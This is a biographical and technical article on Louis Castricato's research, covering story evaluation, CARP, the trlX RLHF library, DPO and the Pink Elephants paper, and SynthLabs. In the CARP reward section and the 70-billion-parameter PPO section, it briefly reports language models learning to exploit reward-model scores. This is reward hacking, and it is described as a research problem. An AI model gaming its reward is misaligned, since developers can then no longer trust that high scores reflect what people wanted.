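# Louis Castricato: career and research from EleutherAI and CarperAI to SynthLabs and Overworld

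## Education, research on stories and the start at EleutherAI, to 2022

Louis Castricato is a computer scientist who runs Overworld, a startup that builds world models, which generate an environment frame by frame in response to a user's actions. Before that he spent years working on language models, starting with how well they tell stories. He helped build the open research collective EleutherAI, then co-founded CarperAI, which made open-source training software, and SynthLabs, a company that works on alignment, or getting models to behave as people want. Associated Press reporter O'Brien (2026) writes in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* that Castricato was in his eighth year of studying large language models when he began to feel he had reached a dead end, and that he quit his studies at Brown University to start Overworld.

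### Language models and RLHF

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a program generates text by repeatedly picking one and appending it. This training teaches the model what text tends to look like, but not which of two plausible continuations a reader would prefer, and making that choice is most of the difficulty in writing a story.

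RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, addresses this in three steps. People first compare two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one, many thousands of times over. Developers then use those choices to train a reward model, a network that reads any output and returns a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

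P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two outputs, and P is the probability that a person prefers A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give about 73%, as do scores of 12 and 11. A difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

In the last step, the language model writes text, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. Most early RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the language model can change in one update. Developers also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's word probabilities drift away from those of the original model. The reward model only approximates human readers' judgments and gets some of them wrong. A language model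 trained against it for long enough without constraints tends to produce odd text that scores well but that nobody would choose. Castricato's group had this problem in 2022 even with the penalty.

### Georgia Tech, Brown and EleutherAI

In *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, an early 2024 Interconnects interview by the researcher Nathan Lambert, Castricato says that he did his master's in human evaluation and that it left him careful about any claim involving people. He does not name the university, but it was probably Georgia Tech. His papers from March to December 2021 carry a Georgia Tech address, and two of them are about getting reliable judgments of stories from human readers. His address was at Brown by October 2022, so he probably moved between December 2021 and then.

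An address does not prove that he earned a degree, though. His first degree, the year of his master's and the names of his supervisors remain unconfirmed. Mark Riedl, a Georgia Tech researcher on automated storytelling, is the last author on three of Castricato's papers from 2021 and 2022. Supervisors in computer science are usually listed last, but that does not confirm that Riedl supervised him. If O'Brien's count of eight years is right, Castricato started working on language models around 2018, about three years before the earliest of these papers.

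EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord who wanted open counterparts to GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI offered only as a paid service. The group released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and later the models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, both of which Castricato later used for comparison. The exact date he joined is unknown, but he was there by March 2021, when he gave EleutherAI as an affiliation on a paper about narrative. EleutherAI's *Publications and Preprints* lists that paper among the group's early work, alongside the Pile. In the interview he says he helped to build the community. His published work with the group in this first period was research on stories, much of it with Stella Biderman, a mathematics graduate and a central figure in the group.

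### Measuring whether a story makes sense

The standard automatic measures of generated text check how closely it resembles a reference text, so they give original stories lower scores. Researchers can instead ask people whether a story is coherent, but one reader may take that to mean its grammar and another its plot. Castricato's first papers tried to define coherence more precisely.

Castricato and Biderman wrote *Towards a Model-Theoretic View of Narratives* (2021) with Rogelio Cardona-Rivera of the University of Utah and David Thue of Carleton University, for a workshop on narrative understanding. The paper applies model theory, the branch of logic that studies which possible worlds make a set of sentences true, to stories. A narrator has a world in mind but can convey only part of it. For example, "Jay wears blue. Ali plays cards with Jay" doesn't specify the colour of Ali's clothes,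 so many worlds fit. Each new event rules some of them out. An event that overturns most of a reader's beliefs is a "kernel", a term from the literary theorist Roland Barthes, and the minor events leading up to it are "satellites". On this view, a story is coherent to the degree that the worlds a reader still finds plausible agree with each other. The paper contains no experiments.

A month later, in *Fabula Entropy Indexing*, Castricato, Frazier and colleagues (2021) introduced a way to test the idea on people. ("Fabula" is the narratologists' word for everything that happens in the story's world, told or untold.) They asked readers true/false questions about a story and measured how much the readers disagreed, regardless of whether their answers were right. They measured disagreement as entropy. If a share p of readers answers yes, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is 0.47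 when nine readers in ten agree and 1 when they split evenly. They averaged this over two kinds of question, one about fixed facts of the world and one about how events follow from each other. The March paper had sketched the same two indices, but its printed formulas average the share of worlds in which a statement holds, which does not measure disagreement.

For the first sort, they took nine passages by writers such as Tolstoy and Rumi and had outsiders swap adjectives and adverbs for their opposites. For the second, they assembled nine plots from a 1920s manual of plot points and shuffled three of the five points in each. They recruited 180 people, none of whom saw both versions. As predicted, the spoiled stories produced higher entropy on both indices. The paper gives no significance test, on the grounds that such tests are undefined for entropy distributions. But it seems possible to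 test significance by shuffling the labels "original" and "spoiled" across stories and seeing how often chance produces as large a gap. The questions are a deeper problem. One asks whether the events in line 3 contradict those in line 2. If the contradiction is obvious, every reader says yes, and the spoiled story gets the same entropy as a sound one.

The index proved usable. *Automated Story Generation as Question-Answering* (Castricato, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) describes EDGAR, a system that writes a story backwards from its ending. EDGAR generates questions about why a character did something or what the character needed in order to do it, drafts fifteen answers to each, adds the best one to the start of the text, and repeats the process. The answering model was trained on a Reddit forum of simple explanations, and the team had to block more than 700 phrases to keep the forum's style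 out of the stories. EDGAR's stories had 15.9% lower entropy than those of a language model that also wrote backwards, and readers in a separate questionnaire judged them about twice as coherent, though each system supplied only eleven stories. Each comparison also needed a new group of paid readers, so nobody could use the index inside a training loop, where a model may need scores for many thousands of drafts.

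### CARP: learning from editors' comments

CARP, short for Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing, was an attempt to evaluate stories with a model instead of a crowd. For *Cut the CARP* (2021), Matiana, Smith and colleagues gathered more than 80,000 unpublished stories, along with 1,378,696 comments other people had made on specific passages. Most comments were critical, and these were about twice as long as the positive ones, which made them more informative.

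The method follows CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions. One network turns a passage into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a second does the same for a critique. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction. In training, the program compares each of 2,048 passages with each of their 2,048 critiques, about four million combinations, and adjusts both networks to raise the scores of the true pairs and lower the rest. Critics often quote the passage they are discussing, and a model could match the pair by the quotation alone, so the team masked any run of four or more words that appeared in both texts. They also replaced names. Once trained, CARP can score any short passage against any comment, such as "This kind of drags on", without further training.

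To test CARP, the team collected seven short stories from colleagues who did not know about the project. Two hundred people read three stories each and picked the comments that fitted from a list of nine. The researchers turned the votes for each story into a distribution over the nine comments and compared it with CARP's distribution. The largest version, with 715 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), came closest, with a similarity of 0.9 on some stories. This is a little less impressive than it looks, because the distributions have only positive entries, so the similarity cannot fall below zero as a correlation coefficient can. The comparison with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, is more informative. The team tried GPT-J with two different prompts and also after further training on the same critiques. All three attempts did worse than CARP, and the one with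 the extra training did worst, so CARP's result depended on the contrastive set-up and not on the critiques alone.

The test set had seven stories and nine comments, which gave 63 numbers to match. In the interview, Castricato says the claimed correlation with human evaluation held only for a "very very carefully created test set" and perhaps one slightly bigger. He warns others against checking a measure against people on a few examples and then trusting it everywhere. The paper's abstract reports a strong correlation without mentioning that limit. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the sites that hosted the stories kept control of the data and wished to remain anonymous.

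He also misremembers some details of the paper. He recalls comparing rankings with Spearman's coefficient, but the paper uses cosine similarity and a second measure of distance between distributions. He also mentions collecting edits of the stories, although the dataset contains passages and comments but no revised drafts.

In the interview, Castricato says he thinks he wrote the first paper on critiques and revisions. He later calls it the first or second, and guesses that it preceded one from OpenAI by about a month. *Cut the CARP* appeared in October 2021. The earlier critique work cited in *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2022) includes a paper by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues on training with written feedback, from April 2022, and OpenAI's paper on self-critiquing models, from June 2022, eight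 months after CARP. "One of the first" is therefore a fair description for learning from critiques. Establishing that it was the first would require a search of everything before October 2021, and "revisions" does not fit, since CARP neither received a rewritten draft nor produced one. According to the paper's list of contributions, Shahbuland Matiana built and trained the model, Biderman negotiated for the data and led the writing, and Castricato ran the evaluation, designed the prompts and oversaw the project.

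### Turning the critic into a reward

A model that scores stories can also be used to train a model that writes them. Castricato tried this with PPO in 2021 and, by his account, found that neither the method nor the available software was ready. By October 2022 he had co-founded CarperAI to work on such software, and he and Alexander Havrilla of Georgia Tech led a second attempt, with Matiana and Riedl among the co-authors.

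The team used CARP's score for how well a story matched a stated criterion as the reward. CARP had already learned from the editors' comments, so the team skipped the step in ordinary RLHF where people choose between pairs of outputs. The stories came from a 750-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small language model, which the team first trained on simple five-sentence stories. GPT-2 received the first five tokens of a story and generated up to 60 more. CARP scored the continuation, and PPO updated GPT-2's last two layers, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. A run took about an hour on one GPU.

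It worked unevenly. For some criteria, the writing model learned to exploit CARP's scores and its output collapsed. For others, it learned nothing. Castricato and colleagues attributed this to CARP giving middling scores to almost everything, which left PPO with little signal for distinguishing good continuations from bad ones. To make the reward coarser, they grouped the critiques by similarity into 91 clusters, leaving half of the critiques unclustered. They named the clusters by hand and kept six that were clearly distinct: family, music, accidents, religion, fighting and vivid imagery. Then they retrained CARP to sort stories into these classes, with 1,000 examples for each. A second version classified the main character as good, neutral or evil, using labels that GPT-J had produced. The revised model, CARP CoOp, is named after the technique they used to learn a prompt for each class.

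Twenty-five people each read 44 story segments and chose the label that fitted best. The systems used for comparison were GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model given the criterion in its prompt, and GeDi, which uses a second model to shift the writing model's word probabilities towards a topic. The figures are the share of segments for which readers picked the intended label.

| System | Topic | Character's morality |
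|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with GeDi | 37.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-NeoX with a prompt | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2 with original CARP | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-2 with CARP CoOp | 61.5% | 67.5% |

Guessing would give about 17% in the first column and 33% in the second. The original CARP beat the much larger GPT-NeoX by less than five points in each, so most of the gain came from repairing the reward. GPT-NeoX did better only on religion. The 1,100 readings were spread over 36 combinations of system and label, or about 31 each, which is too few to conclude much about any single topic.

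The abstract describes the trained model as "preferred" over one twenty times its size, but readers said only what a story was about, not which one they liked. One sample for the imagery label has a creature "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness". The paper calls its results an upper bound of sorts because the six classes chosen were well separated, and it reports that in early trials the model often confused extreme violence with humour. CARP handled only short passages. It also combined the comments of many editors into one scorer, and the paper says the method could not tune a story to the taste of a particular editor or reader.

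## Building open RLHF software at CarperAI, 2022 to 2023

In 2021 Castricato had trouble with TRL, short for Transformer Reinforcement Learning, a library that Leandro von Werra had written for small-scale experiments. In the Interconnects interview Castricato calls it buggy and abandoned. He and Havrilla copied the code and added support for DeepSpeed, Microsoft software that splits the training of a large model across many GPUs. They meant to merge their changes back into TRL, but they came to think that engineers at a company or a lab wouldn't use the result without a full rewrite. They designed the rewrite around EleutherAI's GPU cluster and called it trlX. Castricato says that because trlX worked on EleutherAI's cluster, other organisations could run it on theirs, and that he and Havrilla set up CarperAI to build it for them.

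Several other people wrote parts of trlX. Castricato is listed first in the citation for the software (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, *trlX*, 2023) and last on the conference paper about it, where Havrilla is first. Neither includes a breakdown of who did what.

### The model CarperAI promised

CarperAI introduced itself as the newest lab within EleutherAI. The announcement is undated, but it came a week after the release of trlX and doesn't mention ChatGPT, so it is probably from autumn 2022. The lab promised to use RLHF to train a model to follow instructions, and to release it openly. OpenAI had already trained such a model, InstructGPT, but only sold access to it as a service. The new model was to be "Chinchilla-optimal", meaning its size and the amount of training text would be balanced to get the most out of the available computing power.

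EleutherAI and a startup called Multi were to train the model. Scale AI and Humanloop were to help collect the human feedback, and Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models, was to host the trained model. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, is listed at the end with no stated role.

According to one line of the announcement, CarperAI "will release" the model, but according to the next, the model is already trained. The second line is almost certainly a mistake, because in the rest of the text both the training and the collection of feedback are still to come.

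CarperAI probably never released this model. In April 2023 Stability AI, which by then was working closely with CarperAI, presented StableVicuna as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. It could hardly have made that claim if CarperAI had already released the model it promised. It is unknown why the original plan failed.

StableVicuna was a more modest project. CarperAI's Duy Phung started from Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot that other researchers had built on Meta's LLaMA model. He trained it further on example conversations, many of them written by OpenAI's models, then trained a reward model on about half a million preferences and ran PPO with trlX. Stability AI published only the difference between StableVicuna's weights and LLaMA's, so users had to apply to Meta for the LLaMA weights. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry,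 Meta never disclosed LLaMA's training data. CarperAI had promised a model that outsiders could study from the first stage of training, but only the last stages of StableVicuna's training were open.

### How trlX works

A user gives trlX a language model and either a function that scores text or a collection of scored text. The project's front page, CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, has a toy example of each. The example function counts how many times "cats" appears in the output, and the example collection gives "dolphins" a score of 1 and "geese" a score of 100. A scoring function suits PPO, and a scored collection suits ILQL (implicit language Q-learning).

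Each round of PPO starts with the usual RLHF steps. The language model writes a batch of answers, and each answer gets the reward model's score minus the drift penalty. PPO then works out which parts of an answer led to the score. It uses a value function, which is another network or an extra output on the same one, to estimate at each token (a word or part of a word) how much reward is still to come. The advantage, A, is the actual result minus the expected one. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

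PPO's limit on the size of each update comes from the formula it uses here. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" confines ρ to the range between its two limits, and ε is usually 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% and turned out better than expected. Raising it to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing until the next batch of answers.

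Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, an early 2023 tutorial, uses trlX to summarise Reddit posts. Because the raw reward scores vary widely, it subtracts the reward model's score for a human-written summary of the same post from each generated summary's score. A generated summary then gets a positive reward only if the reward model scores it higher than the human one.

ILQL skips the writing step during training. As *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) describes, it learns from a fixed set of scored text. For each token it learns Q, the reward to expect if that token comes next, and for each position it learns V, the reward to expect from that point if the text continues well. An extra term in training holds down Q for tokens the data doesn't support, since the algorithm never gets to try them and find out that they are bad. When the model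 generates text, these estimates adjust its usual probabilities p:

adjusted p(token) ∝ p(token) · exp(β(Q − V))

β controls how strongly the estimates affect token probabilities. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and Q − V is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, a β of 1 changes the probabilities to about 36% and 64%. Castricato credits trlX with most of ILQL's early use and doubts that anyone in the wider open-source community was using ILQL without trlX.

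PPO uses a lot of memory because it keeps three models of similar size loaded at once: the one in training, a frozen copy for measuring drift, and the reward model. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi et al., 2023) describes two main ways to save memory. The "Hydra" design freezes the lower layers and shares them between the model in training and the frozen copy, so the GPU stores them once. On a simple task of writing positive text, freezing about half the layers did not lower the best reward, and for larger models it saved nearly half the memory. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. On a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it trained 0.03% of the parameters and cut memory use to a third.

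On one machine with several GPUs, trlX gives each GPU different examples, and DeepSpeed spreads the data stored for updating the weights among them. This is enough for models of up to 20 billion parameters. In an example from the trlX documentation, seven GPUs train GPT-J and an eighth runs the reward model. Larger models need several machines and NVIDIA's NeMo-Megatron software, which can put different layers on different GPUs, split the calculations inside one layer, or split a long text into sections.

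### The 2023 experiments

Havrilla and colleagues tested trlX by repeating two well-known projects, OpenAI's on summarising Reddit posts and Anthropic's on helpful conversation. For each project, they first trained baseline models of several sizes, up to 20 billion parameters, to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then trained models with PPO and with ILQL, and asked people to choose between each model's answers and those of the baseline of the same size.

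On summaries, PPO won more than 70% of comparisons at 6 and 20 billion parameters. ILQL did slightly worse, but readers often preferred its shorter summaries to the baseline's. In conversation, both methods won at least 60% of comparisons at every size, down to 160 million parameters. For ILQL, the team labelled each preferred answer +1 and each rejected one −1. This worked better than using scores from their reward model, which picked the answer people preferred only 72% of the time, so training on its scores passed its mistakes on to ILQL.

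The abstract describes these win rates as comparable to those of the original projects. For summaries the comparison is loose, because the OpenAI figure shown alongside is a win rate against human-written summaries, while the trlX models were compared with their own baselines. The paper also doesn't report how many people took part or how many pairs they judged. The win rates are decent evidence that the software worked, but weaker evidence that it matched OpenAI's results.

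The team also ran the conversation models on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Averaged over the six, the accuracies are:

| Training | 6.9 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 40.7% | 48.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 33.7% | 38.3% |
| PPO alone | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| ILQL | 39.7% | 48.2% |

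Nearly all of this loss, which researchers call an "alignment tax" and often blame on RLHF, came from the supervised step. At 20 billion parameters, TriviaQA (giving a short factual answer) and LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage) account for about two thirds of the drop. A model that has just learned to talk like an assistant might fail both tests because of its style, so it may still have had the knowledge. Skipping the supervised step wasn't a general solution, since PPO without it worked only on the two largest models.

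There is less evidence for the abstract's claim that trlX supports models "up to and exceeding 70 billion" parameters. The human evaluations only covered models up to 20 billion. For the largest model, OPT-66B, the paper reports only speed, at 0.043 examples per second per GPU against 0.076 for Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft's comes from LoRA, while trlX was training half the model. At 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, where the two set-ups were more similar, trlX was 5% to 7% slower.

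ILQL needed much less compute with LoRA. Training the 20-billion-parameter model took 156 minutes on 32 GPUs without LoRA (about 83 GPU-hours) and 28 minutes on 16 GPUs with it (about 7.5 GPU-hours), for almost the same reward. The paper reports that ILQL uses a small fraction of the compute PPO does, but gives no matching PPO time.

### PPO at 70 billion parameters

Speaking from memory in the early 2024 interview, Castricato said that most of CarperAI's problems with trlX involved scaling PPO to models of 70 to 100 billion parameters. Runs of that size, he said, typically took about 100 GPUs.

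One problem was the value function. Its estimates are close to random at the start of training, so the advantages are too, and PPO updates the language model in arbitrary directions. CarperAI had to train the value function by itself before updating the language model.

The other problem was copying weights between systems. PPO alternates between generating answers and updating the model, and software is rarely good at both. trlX used a different system for generation from the one that NVIDIA's Megatron training software expected, so after every update it had to copy the new weights across without rebuilding the generation system. Castricato doesn't think CarperAI ever found an efficient way to do this, and he doubts that NVIDIA did in its own toolkit, apparently the one described in *NeMo-Aligner* (2024). He recalls that CPU work took up about 80% of the time, and that the team considered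 replacing the Python code between generation and training with a faster language such as Rust. The conference paper doesn't give that figure, but it reports that generating answers can take up to ten times as long as one training pass.

His remedy for PPO's instability is early stopping. A team starts as many runs as it can, watches the first three or four updates, and stops the ones that look bad. In his example, it starts 300 runs and keeps three, which might produce a good model within a day or two. He offers this as advice and doesn't claim that CarperAI ever did it at full scale. At 100 GPUs per run, 300 simultaneous runs would need 30,000 GPUs. Havrilla and colleagues also used early stopping, but they did so to end a run before the model learned to exploit the reward model.

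### ChatGPT and the hobbyists

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and credited RLHF for much of its behavior. Interest in trlX jumped, and Castricato recalls its GitHub stars, which users add to bookmark a project, rising very quickly. SourcePulse's *trlx by CarperAI* put the total at 4,741 in 2026. But he admits that CarperAI was badly placed to benefit, because it had designed trlX for companies with perhaps a thousand GPUs and an engineering team that already used DeepSpeed or Megatron. The people who came were mostly bloggers and hobbyists. He remembers working on a model of about 40 billion parameters while someone asked for help with one of 400 million.

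On 9 December Hugging Face published *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explanation for those newcomers by Lambert, Castricato, von Werra and Havrilla. Von Werra had written TRL, and Castricato and Havrilla had forked it. Lambert says that Castricato supplied most of the information. The article explains pretraining, the reward model and PPO. It also acknowledges that a reward model needs roughly 50,000 labelled comparisons, more than most university labs could afford, and that labellers often disagree. It recommends trlX for models of up to 33 billion parameters and promises support for 200 billion, though a year later the conference paper claimed a lower figure, 70 billion and above.

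trlX did become easier for small users. By the time of the paper it had a recommended set-up for a single GPU, and the authors reported that Hydra and LoRA together could fit RLHF for a medium-sized model onto a consumer graphics card. PPO was still hard to tune, though, and Castricato himself later said that it made little sense for "random hackers".

### What became of trlX

Development of trlX seems to have stopped. In June 2026 its front page still offered only PPO and ILQL, not DPO, the simpler method that many small teams had adopted by early 2024. Its example models all dated from 2023 or earlier, and the most recent work cited there was the December 2023 paper. The page has no notice that the project is closed, but fixes seem unlikely.

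TRL, the library Castricato had dismissed, outlasted trlX. Hugging Face took it over and expanded it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as production-ready for all the major reinforcement learning methods for language models. *OpenRLHF* (2024) handles larger models, with more than 70 billion parameters. It uses Ray to spread the different models over GPUs and uses vLLM, a dedicated generation engine, to write the answers, which addresses the same division between generation and training that had troubled CarperAI. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites trlX alongside OpenRLHF and newer systems such as DORA, which runs the stages of training asynchronously so that one doesn't have to wait for another.

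### Stability AI

CarperAI joined Stability AI soon after launching, though the exact date is unclear. In early 2023 EleutherAI already counted Castricato among the people who had left to start their own organisations, and by July Stability AI was calling CarperAI its lab. *Why We Invested In Synth Labs* (Stewart and Dixit, 2024) gives his title there as Head of LLMs (large language models). Stewart and Dixit work for M12, Microsoft's venture fund, which was investing in his next company.

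Castricato is credited with shipping Stable Beluga 2, a 70-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 2. Stability AI's *Stable Beluga 2* page lists him third of five authors. The team trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on 600,000 synthetic examples, not by RLHF, the lab's speciality. They followed Microsoft's Orca project, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's step-by-step explanations. Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023) reports that Stable Beluga 2 ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models on 27 July. The licence prohibited commercial use.

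Stability AI had removed training examples that came from the leaderboard's tests, and Hugging Face reproduced the scores. Small differences on such tests still call for caution. According to a story from Castricato's time at the company, his team was evaluating StableLM, another Stability AI model, and its scores rose when they added a line to each prompt saying that OpenAI had trained it.

He left Stability AI in the summer of 2023 and went back to EleutherAI, saying that he missed being an engineer. The investors Stewart and Dixit seem to give a different order. They mention CarperAI, then a post as research scientist at EleutherAI, and say that he "later" joined Stability AI. The interview is more likely to be right. In it he says he has been a research scientist at EleutherAI for about the last six months, which puts that job after Stability AI. *trlX* (Castricato, 2023), a one-page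 abstract for a software workshop, also lists EleutherAI as his only affiliation in December 2023. He worked at EleutherAI twice, before CarperAI and after Stability AI, and Stewart and Dixit probably treated the two periods as one.

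## EleutherAI again and SynthLabs, 2023 to 2025

Castricato returned to EleutherAI as open-source developers were starting to replace PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO). In the Interconnects interview, he says the group wanted to know whether their preference data should change too, and that it clearly should. PPO uses the data to train a reward model, which only has to learn to tell better answers from worse ones, whereas DPO trains the language model on the answers themselves, so each pair has to show it what a better answer looks like.

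### DPO and the case for ILQL

A Stanford team led by Rafael Rafailov, who later worked at SynthLabs, introduced DPO in 2023. Ordinary RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward after subtracting a penalty for drift, with a number β setting the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution: take the original model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward of an answer y as

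reward(y) = β log(π(y) / πref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π is the best model and πref the original one. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs, minimising

loss = −log σ(β log(π(yw) / πref(yw)) − β log(π(yl) / πref(yl)))

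Here yw is the preferred answer, yl is the rejected one, π is now the model in training, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The formula then gives the preferred answer a 67% chance of winning if β is 0.5, but only 53% if β is 0.1. With a larger β, smaller changes produce the same result, so the model stays closer to where it started.

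DPO doesn't generate any text during training, and developers can compute the original model's probabilities in advance so that only one model has to stay in memory. Castricato says DPO therefore needs about as little computing power as ordinary fine-tuning, which hobbyists do on gaming GPUs. But DPO may work less well because the model never learns from its own new answers. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, cite evidence that methods that keep generating answers during training can do better.

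Castricato thinks timing had a lot to do with DPO's success. If ILQL had come out a week after ChatGPT, he argues, everyone would have used it and built their tools around it. His argument partly fits the dates, since the ILQL paper appeared about five months before ChatGPT and the DPO paper about six months after. But DPO's simplicity probably mattered at least as much. CarperAI had put ILQL into trlX early on, so people who came to the library after ChatGPT could probably have tried it. Castricato also admits that ILQL had stability problems and was more complicated than DPO. His own team tried ILQL for its next paper and couldn't find settings that worked, because the model either failed to follow its instructions or wrote incoherent text.

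### Pink elephants

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem with telling a language model not to mention something. The developer's instruction contains the forbidden name, which can make the model more likely to bring it up. The paper calls the forbidden subject the "Pink Elephant" and the subject the model should discuss instead the "Grey Elephant."

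In the paper's example, a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities has instructions not to bring up American ones. When the conversation turns to Stanford, a bad reply calls it an amazing school and asks which of its programmes interest the student. A good reply apologises for being unable to answer questions about American universities and offers help with British ones.

To produce such pairs, the team simplified Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a model critiques and revises its own answers, and developers train it on the revisions. The model then writes new answers, an AI ranks them, and the rankings guide further training. Direct Principle Feedback (DPF) skips the ranking and uses DPO to train the model, with the draft as the rejected answer and the revision as the preferred one. A revision can change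 little beyond the fault that the critique identified, while two separately written answers can differ in length, tone and much else. At about the same time, a Hugging Face team reproducing Constitutional AI independently ran DPO on drafts and revisions.

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 200 everyday topics and then about 2,500 pairs of rival subjects, such as Nike and Adidas, and filtered both lists by hand. They generated most of the text with Stable Beluga 2, the model Castricato had worked on at Stability AI. For each conversation, it produced a plan that moved from the Grey Elephant to the Pink one, then the dialogue, a critique of the chatbot's last reply and a revised reply. The researchers withheld the plan during the revision step because the model tended to leave the Pink Elephant in when the plan was included. This process produced 162,000 conversations. The final run took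 about 2,000 GPU hours, and prototyping took at least ten times that.

The team then trained two versions of OpenHermes, an instruction-following model that other developers had built on Llama 2. They held back 2% of the data for the test, using pairs of subjects that didn't appear in training. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the Pink Elephant directly or indirectly. Two authors checked 200 of its judgments and agreed with 98.5% and 94.5% of them. The table gives the share of replies that mentioned the Pink Elephant.

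| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B with DPF | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B with DPF | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The instruction had no effect on the original OpenHermes models, but after DPF it cut mentions by half or more. Scores on general tests barely changed. According to the abstract, the 13-billion-parameter model performs as well as GPT-4, which is fair given margins of error of about one point on each figure. But the test conversations came from the same process as the training data, which gave the DPF models an advantage over GPT-4 and Llama.

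The results also don't settle Castricato's original question. The paper argues that revisions make better DPO data than rankings, but the team didn't test this by training a model on ranked answers to the same prompts. Apart from the failed ILQL run, every comparison was with a model that had only received the instruction. The scoring is also a little odd, because the good reply in the universities example names American universities, which a strict judge would count as a failure. The team didn't test instructions to avoid two subjects at once or a whole category.

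Castricato and Nathan Lile came up with the problem and the method. Castricato also wrote the data generation software and the training code, and filtered the data. Hailey Schoelkopf of EleutherAI trained the models. Other researchers later returned to the question of what matters when a model learns from paired data. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes work from early 2025 on a "delta learning hypothesis" about this question.

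### SynthLabs

By the time the paper came out in February 2024, Castricato and Lile had a company, SynthLabs, which had lent EleutherAI some GPUs for the project. Bloomberg's Metz (2024) reported in *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work* that SynthLabs began as a project inside EleutherAI, run by Castricato, Lile and Stella Biderman, by then EleutherAI's executive director. Castricato said in February 2024 that he had been building the company's platform for six to eight months, so he probably started soon after he left Stability AI.

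Lile, a former chief of staff at Stability AI, became chief executive and Castricato chief technology officer. The third founder was Francis deSouza, who had run the gene-sequencing company Illumina. Biderman became an adviser. Microsoft's M12 and First Spark Ventures, the fund of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, co-led the first funding round. The company wouldn't tell Metz how much it had raised.

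SynthLabs promised an alignment platform that customers could audit from start to finish. Castricato said a customer would state its criteria, and the platform would test a model against them, show where it failed and retrain it, repeating the process as feedback came in. Stewart and Dixit, writing for M12, argued that companies were spending weeks or months and a lot of human labour on keeping their models aligned, and that SynthLabs could use AI feedback to do this at scale. They gave no measurements or results from customers.

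Castricato told Metz that the company had already built tools for evaluating models on complex topics, but its known public releases are papers, datasets and research code. Lile, interviewed for M12 that December by McNulty (2024) in *Founders Feature*, called SynthLabs "first and foremost a research lab" and said he wanted it to lead open research on post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. He talked about bringing research into production but didn't name a product. It is unknown whether any customer used the platform.

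### Whose preferences count

In the early 2024 interview, Castricato says companies and researchers mean very different things by alignment. A company wants a model that serves its business goals, acts in keeping with the company's culture and the model's role there, and doesn't cause legal trouble or bad publicity. Standard benchmarks don't measure much of this. His example is Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, a problem he thinks no general benchmark would have found.

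He recorded the interview while Google was being criticized because its Gemini model had forced racial diversity into pictures of historical scenes. He considers adding demographic terms to users' prompts a hack that gets a company 90% of the way in 1% of the time. He thinks balanced training data is a better solution, but a company can't easily add it after training the model, and it is hard to know which data to change. He has trained several models on one preference dataset, each with a different random tenth missing, and they behaved differently in ways he could hardly describe, let alone trace to the missing examples.

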